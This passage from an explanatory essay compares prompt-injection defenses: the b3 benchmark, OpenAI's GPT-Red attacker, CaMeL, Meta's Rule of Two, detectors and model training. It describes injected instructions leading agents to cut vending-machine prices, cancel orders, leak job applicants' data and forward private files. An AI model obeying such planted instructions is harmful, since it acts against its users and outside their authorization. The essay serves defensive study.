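- **L1** has a system prompt with minimal security instructions.
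- **L2** has a more detailed system prompt and, where relevant, more harmless text around the attack.
- **L3** adds a judge to L1: the same model, called again to check for attacks.

These levels have nothing to do with Guard's thresholds of the same names. The benchmark did not test Guard or any other external defense.

To collect attacks, Lakera recruited 947 people for a new version of Gandalf built around the ten applications. It randomly assigned each person to one of seven models. Players saw a score from 0 to 100 after each attempt and needed more than 75 to advance. They produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935, or about 6%, succeeded. The researchers sent every successful attack to all seven models and kept the seven best for each version of each application, 210 in all. They withheld the strongest attacks from the public dataset, which makes misuse harder and keeps model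 developers from training on the test.

Every model then faces the 21 attacks collected for an application in each of its three versions, five times over. The vulnerability score is the average result:

V = (1/30) Σᵢ (1/21) Σₐ (1/5) Σₖ s(i, a, k)

Here s(i, a, k) is the score, from 0 to 1, of attack a against snapshot i on try k. It comes from fixed measures, such as how much of a secret system prompt appears in the answer. The researchers did not use an LLM to score attacks in the game because players could have attacked the scorer instead. A lower V means a more secure model. With reasoning on, Grok 4 had a V of 0.20 and Qwen3-32B had a V of 0.59.

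Reports at launch gave the benchmark's size as 19,433 attacks and 31 models, but the revised paper reports 194,331 attacks and tests 34 models. The smaller attack count is probably a typo, since it is the larger one without its last digit. The extra models seem to have been added later, because one of the models tested, a version of GPT-5.1, dates from two weeks after the launch.

Most models were more secure when they reasoned before answering, but very small ones, such as GPT-5 nano, became less secure. Size by itself made no meaningful difference. With reasoning on, larger models did somewhat better, mostly in the step from tiny to small. Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model in its family, came first overall. More capable models tended to be more secure, but the two most capable ranked only 8th and 14th, so developers can't rely on size or capability alone to choose a secure model.

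Claude Haiku 4.5 also came first in each of the three defended versions. The researchers conclude from this that the type of defense should not affect which model a developer chooses. The paper's discussion concentrates on the models' ranking, but a stable ranking does not show how much a defense helps. A stronger system prompt could halve every model's score or barely change it and leave the order the same.

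The ranking also depends on the attacks. When the researchers built ten new scenarios and had an LLM adapt the attacks to them, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the original, where 1 would mean an identical order. They found that the quality of the attacks mattered more than the choice of scenarios, which supports Rojas-Carulla's preference for crowdsourcing attacks. They acknowledge that b3 does not measure how useful a model is at its intended task, a notable gap given how much Rojas-Carulla, a co-author, stresses usability elsewhere.

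### OpenAI's automated red teamer

Sixteen months after *Day Zero*, OpenAI announced GPT‑Red, an automated attacker that outperformed people. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes training it by self-play, in which the attacker and a group of defending models improve by competing. GPT‑Red earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure, such as getting a defender to follow an instruction hidden in a web page. The defenders earn a reward when they resist the attack and still finish their original task, so they gain nothing by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT‑Red has to find new kinds of attack.

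OpenAI had GPT-Red and human red-teamers make indirect attacks on GPT-5.1 in scenarios GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%. After practicing on a simulation, GPT-Red also attacked a real AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. It got the machine to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it, also for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

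This bears out Rojas-Carulla's forecast that an automated attacker could surpass people, at least for this kind of attack. The b3 paper said that no strong method was openly available, which is consistent with this result because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal. A security company would struggle to match the computing power used to train GPT-Red, which was as much as OpenAI used for some of its largest post-training runs, the stage that turns a raw language model into a finished product.

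Rojas-Carulla's company uses attacks to train a separate detector, whereas OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6 itself to resist them. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, with no loss of normal capabilities and no increase in needless refusals. However, it was tested against the same attacker it had trained with, and a different one might find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed. OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside red-teamers, layered safeguards and real-time monitoring.

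## How his approach compares with other researchers' defenses

GPT-Red beat the vending machine because a message could lead the machine to change prices and cancel orders. Better screening or training would make that less likely. Other researchers assume that an attacker will sometimes fool the model, and design the surrounding software so that a fooled model can do little harm.

### Limits built into the system

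*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, presents one such design, called CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"). CaMeL builds on a proposal by Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, to divide an assistant between two models. A privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools.

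Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system using a simple request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The privileged model sees only this request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The privileged model never sees the email.
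3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter tags the address as coming from an untrusted source.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the address against a policy. If the address is a trusted one, the reminder goes out. If not, the user can be asked to approve it.

The program fixes what the assistant can do before the assistant reads anyone else's text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. Text in the email may affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a step. An instruction to delete the inbox fails however the attacker words it, because the program has no step that deletes emails.

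The tags and the policy deal with a weakness in Willison's original proposal. An attacker can corrupt the data without changing the plan, for example by getting the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The program then runs as written and mails the wrong person. Only the policy can prevent this, so that part of the protection depends on how well the policy's rules are written.

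The guarantee also doesn't extend automatically to several agents working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three CaMeL agents, in which an orchestrator gave tasks to a database agent and a messaging agent. They planted an instruction in the database, then asked the team to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants. The orchestrator kept to its plan, but it included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. A policy on recipients might have caught this, but none of the agents had one.

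To fix this, the researchers pass untrusted data between agents through a separate channel. Across their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channel. Garby and colleagues (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, show that CaMeL's tags can also miss information that a program gives away by skipping a branch. One such leak is minor, but they argue that systems of this kind often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and that reviewers should examine those exceptions closely.

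Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a much simpler limit, which a developer can apply without a special interpreter. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three properties should not act without supervision. The rule resembles the advice on Martin Fowler's website about sensitive data, untrusted content and outside communication. However, property C also covers harmful changes that don't leak data, such as the change to the vending machine's prices.

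In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) liked the rule but objected that an agent with only A and C could still do damage. Meta then relabeled the two-property combinations in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk". Mick Ayzenberg, a Meta security researcher, explained that B covers any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without B should be working somewhere like a sandbox.

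### What the limits cost

In the revised version of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, chat and office work, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. That is a moderate loss in exchange for a guarantee, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the loss from their multi-agent version tends to shrink as models become more capable.

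Those percentages don't account for the work of writing and maintaining policies, or for what the CaMeL paper calls user fatigue, in which people who see too many approval requests start agreeing to all of them. Willison admires CaMeL but is "deeply nervous" about end users having to think about security policies.

How well built-in limits work also depends on the agent's tools. Two tests of Progent, a system that restricts an agent's tool calls, had very different results. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a program that rewrites its attacks after learning which ones succeeded. Five defenses had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but the rewritten attacks got through all of them except Progent.

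*INFUSE* (2026) tested Progent on command-line agents and found no measurable protection. Progent also reduced the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with utility measurements. A simplified imitation of CaMeL reduced usefulness less but didn't measurably help either. The researchers limit these conclusions to their own adaptations and did not test the full CaMeL. A likely reason for the difference is that one shell command can do almost anything, so permission to run commands grants far more than permission to look up a bank balance.

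### Willison's objection to screening

Willison's favorite thing about CaMeL is that it doesn't add more AI. He argues that a detector trained on past attacks might catch 99% of new ones, but that in application security "99% is a failing grade", because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%. Rojas-Carulla holds nearly the opposite view, that only AI can spot these attacks, though *Day Zero* recommends Willison's blog to readers who want to know more about them.

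The evidence since then mostly favors Willison's premise. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that attackers who adapted to 12 published defenses could get past most of them more than 90% of the time. The study did not test Lakera Guard, but it did test PIGuard, the rival detector that raised far fewer false alarms than Guard in the comparison by Waibl and colleagues. It did not test CaMeL or any similar design, so the result is evidence against filters, prompts and model training, but not against built-in limits.

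Ma and colleagues also tested PIGuard, using a much weaker attacker that learned only whether each attempt had worked. PIGuard stopped all of the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. That is still far better than having no defense against a determined attacker.

Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) adds an economic reason for the weakness. A filter has to be fast, so developers tend to use a smaller model for it than for the application. An attacker can hide an instruction in a puzzle that the application's model can solve but the filter can't. A filter as capable as the main model would avoid this, but it would make every request slower and more expensive. Red Hat concludes that filters are at best a safety net for known attacks.

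Adding layers does not satisfy Willison either. When OpenAI described its overlapping protections for a browser agent in October 2025, he worried that the phrase "defense in depth" would create a false sense of security, because someone will still get through defenses that only make attacks harder. But he welcomed OpenAI's plan to watch all its users' traffic for new attacks and block them quickly, so that each successful attack would work only briefly. Lakera's daily updates to Guard should have a similar benefit, though they would not protect the first targets of a new attack.

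### The reply in Rojas-Carulla's work

Neither *Day Zero* nor the essays Rojas-Carulla published in May and June 2025 answer Willison, but one can piece together a reply from his work. In *Gandalf the Red*, he and his co-authors concede that no existing defense is perfect, so they do not dispute that each one will sometimes fail.

They dispute how much that matters. In Lakera's article on the paper, Rojas-Carulla said that attackers can bypass individual defenses but that combining them "makes it much harder for attackers to succeed." Lakera adds that blocking suspicious users early prevents attackers from making unlimited attempts.

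This answers part of Willison's argument. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the defense flags every failed attempt, and the application closes an account after three flags. An attacker then has about a 3% chance per account (1 − 0.99³) and would need about 34 accounts to match the odds of someone who can make 100 attempts without being blocked. Where new accounts are hard to get, many attackers will give up.

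The reply is much weaker for indirect attacks, because the attacker has no account that the defender could close. Someone could send 10,000 differently worded emails to the users of 10,000 assistants, and a filter that missed 1% would let about 100 through without the attacker retrying any. The Gandalf trial's encouraging results on layers and session limits came from direct attacks, so they don't show how well those defenses work against indirect ones.

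The last part of the reply is that developers cannot always confine an open-ended application. Rojas-Carulla comes close to saying this. In May 2025 he wrote that AI breaks the old assumption that systems are predictable and static enough "to wrap rules around", and in June that fixed rules don't generalize. Neither essay mentions CaMeL, so applying this to it is an inference. The inference needs care because the rules he criticizes in June try to recognize attacks, while CaMeL's rules govern actions and work whether or not anyone recognizes the attack.

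Ma and colleagues provide some support for the inference. They point out that built-in limits need a clear specification of what the agent is supposed to do, and users often don't give one. Limits are easy to enforce when a user asks the agent to pay a particular person a particular amount, but hard when the user asks it to deal with whatever is in the inbox, because what the agent should do then depends on the emails. Detection isn't a good substitute for limits in these open-ended tasks, because their attacks succeeded far more often on them.

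### Training models to resist

A model's developer can also train it to ignore instructions in the material it reads. The application then needs no extra filter or policy, and users notice nothing when the training works. Rojas-Carulla expected this kind of repair to make models less useful. He also warned in *Day Zero* that it often takes a lot of computing power.

At the time there was good evidence that such training did harm. *PromptArmor* (2025), published a few months later, leaves a training method called SecAlign out of its main comparison. The paper's stated reason is that SecAlign did poorly on AgentDojo even without an attack, largely because the training had made the model worse at following instructions.

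OpenAI's results from July 2026 show that the damage is avoidable. On its hardest benchmark of direct attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as OpenAI's best production model from four months earlier. One family of attacks, which imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against Sol. Normal capabilities were unaffected, so Rojas-Carulla's warning now looks too pessimistic for a laboratory with OpenAI's resources. He was right about the computing power, though, given what OpenAI spent on GPT-Red.

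Even so, some attacks succeed against trained models. Sol scored above 97% on several benchmarks of indirect attacks, which could still mean that two or three of every hundred hostile emails succeed. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is also weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and has limited ability with attacks hidden in images. Its attacks are therefore less useful for training models to resist those types, and OpenAI relies on human testers for them.

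Companies that build applications have little control over this kind of protection. In Citi Ventures' *Securing Gen AI*, Lakera's chief executive, David Haber, makes a commercial argument for a separate layer, which lets a company apply one security policy to all its applications, whichever model each uses. Red Hat also wants the application to decide which text to trust, but it would build the distinction into the model. It favors a technique called ASIDE, which applies a fixed rotation to the vectors of any text that the application marks as data. The word "should" then starts out as a different vector in an attacker's text than in the developer's instructions. Pant and colleagues' proof traces the problem to those two vectors being the same. The model still has to learn what the difference means, and Red Hat calls the technique promising but imperfect.

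### One email, three defenses

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarize the morning's email, and one message contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's private files to a stranger.

With CaMeL, the program for this request fetches the messages, has the quarantined model summarize them and displays the result. It has no step for sending anything, so the files are not sent. Under the Rule of Two, the developer chooses among three restrictions. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, which would make it useless for much of an ordinary inbox. It could have no access to private data, which rules out most of what people want from an email assistant. Or it could need the user's approval to write to anyone new, so the user would see a strange draft and might reject it.

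A screening service such as Guard can flag the message before the model reads it. If that fails, it can still flag the attempt to send files during a task that only called for a summary. If both checks miss the attack, the files are sent. A trained model would most likely ignore the instruction and finish the summary, but if it obeyed, the training would provide no further check.

Small changes to the case produce a different picture. The entries below are deductions from how each defense works, not test results.

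| Situation | CaMeL with a policy on recipients | Screening | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user wants a file sent to Bob, and an email gives a false address for him | Asks the user to approve the unknown address | May find nothing suspicious | May find nothing suspicious |
| The user wants a summary, and an email tries to put a phishing link in it | Does not prevent it | Can flag the email or the link | Will probably leave the link out |
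| The user wants a file sent to a new client | Interrupts for approval | Usually allows it | Allows it |
| The user wants the assistant to do whatever the accountant's email asks | Cannot write the full plan in advance | May block the accountant's email | May ignore the accountant's request |

The false address is hard for a detector to catch because the email need not contain any instruction. It can just state that Bob has a new address, as honest emails often do. Against the phishing link, screening adds protection that the built-in limits lack. CaMeL controls the assistant's actions but not the wording of the summary, and the quarantined model that writes the summary has read the attacker's message. Meta likewise warns that its rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answer.

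The accountant's email is a hard case for all three because the user wants the assistant to obey a message from someone else. It is probably safest for the assistant to propose a list of actions for the user to approve, though this is less convenient.

### Whether a detector may be the last barrier

Developers can use all of these defenses together. *AgentSys* (2026) describes model training, detection and system-level control as complementary layers, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) calls CaMeL a defense-in-depth strategy. An email assistant could run on a model trained to resist attacks, use CaMeL's policy to control what it sends, and use a detector to check each summary for phishing links.

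Most of the organizations recommend a mixture of this kind. Meta offers its own attack classifier and presents the Rule of Two as a supplement to older principles such as least privilege. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams to keep an agent's tasks within permitted bounds, and OpenAI also trains its models to resist attacks. Rojas-Carulla also recommends access control alongside screening.

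The approaches differ on agents that have all three of Meta's properties and act without a person watching. Meta requires such agents to have human approval or "another reliable means of validation", which leaves open whether a detector can count as reliable. Willison thinks it can't, because detectors work by probabilities and attackers will look for the cases they get wrong. Meta prefers ordinary software controls and human approval for now, but it is researching whether AI overseers could eventually give the approval.

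Haber is closer to accepting a detector, since he told Citi Ventures that "real protection" comes from a dedicated security layer that enforces a company's policies while the application runs. Rojas-Carulla has not explicitly endorsed relying on a detector alone to stop a harmful action. But he told TestGuild that agents will become so productive that people will slowly stop reviewing their output, and he admitted that nobody yet had great answers about what security would mean then. If he is right, companies will deploy agents for which human approval is no longer practical. Where those agents also do work too open-ended for fixed limits, a detector that is sometimes wrong will be the last defense protecting the user's files from a hidden instruction, and Willison would tell developers not to build such agents yet.
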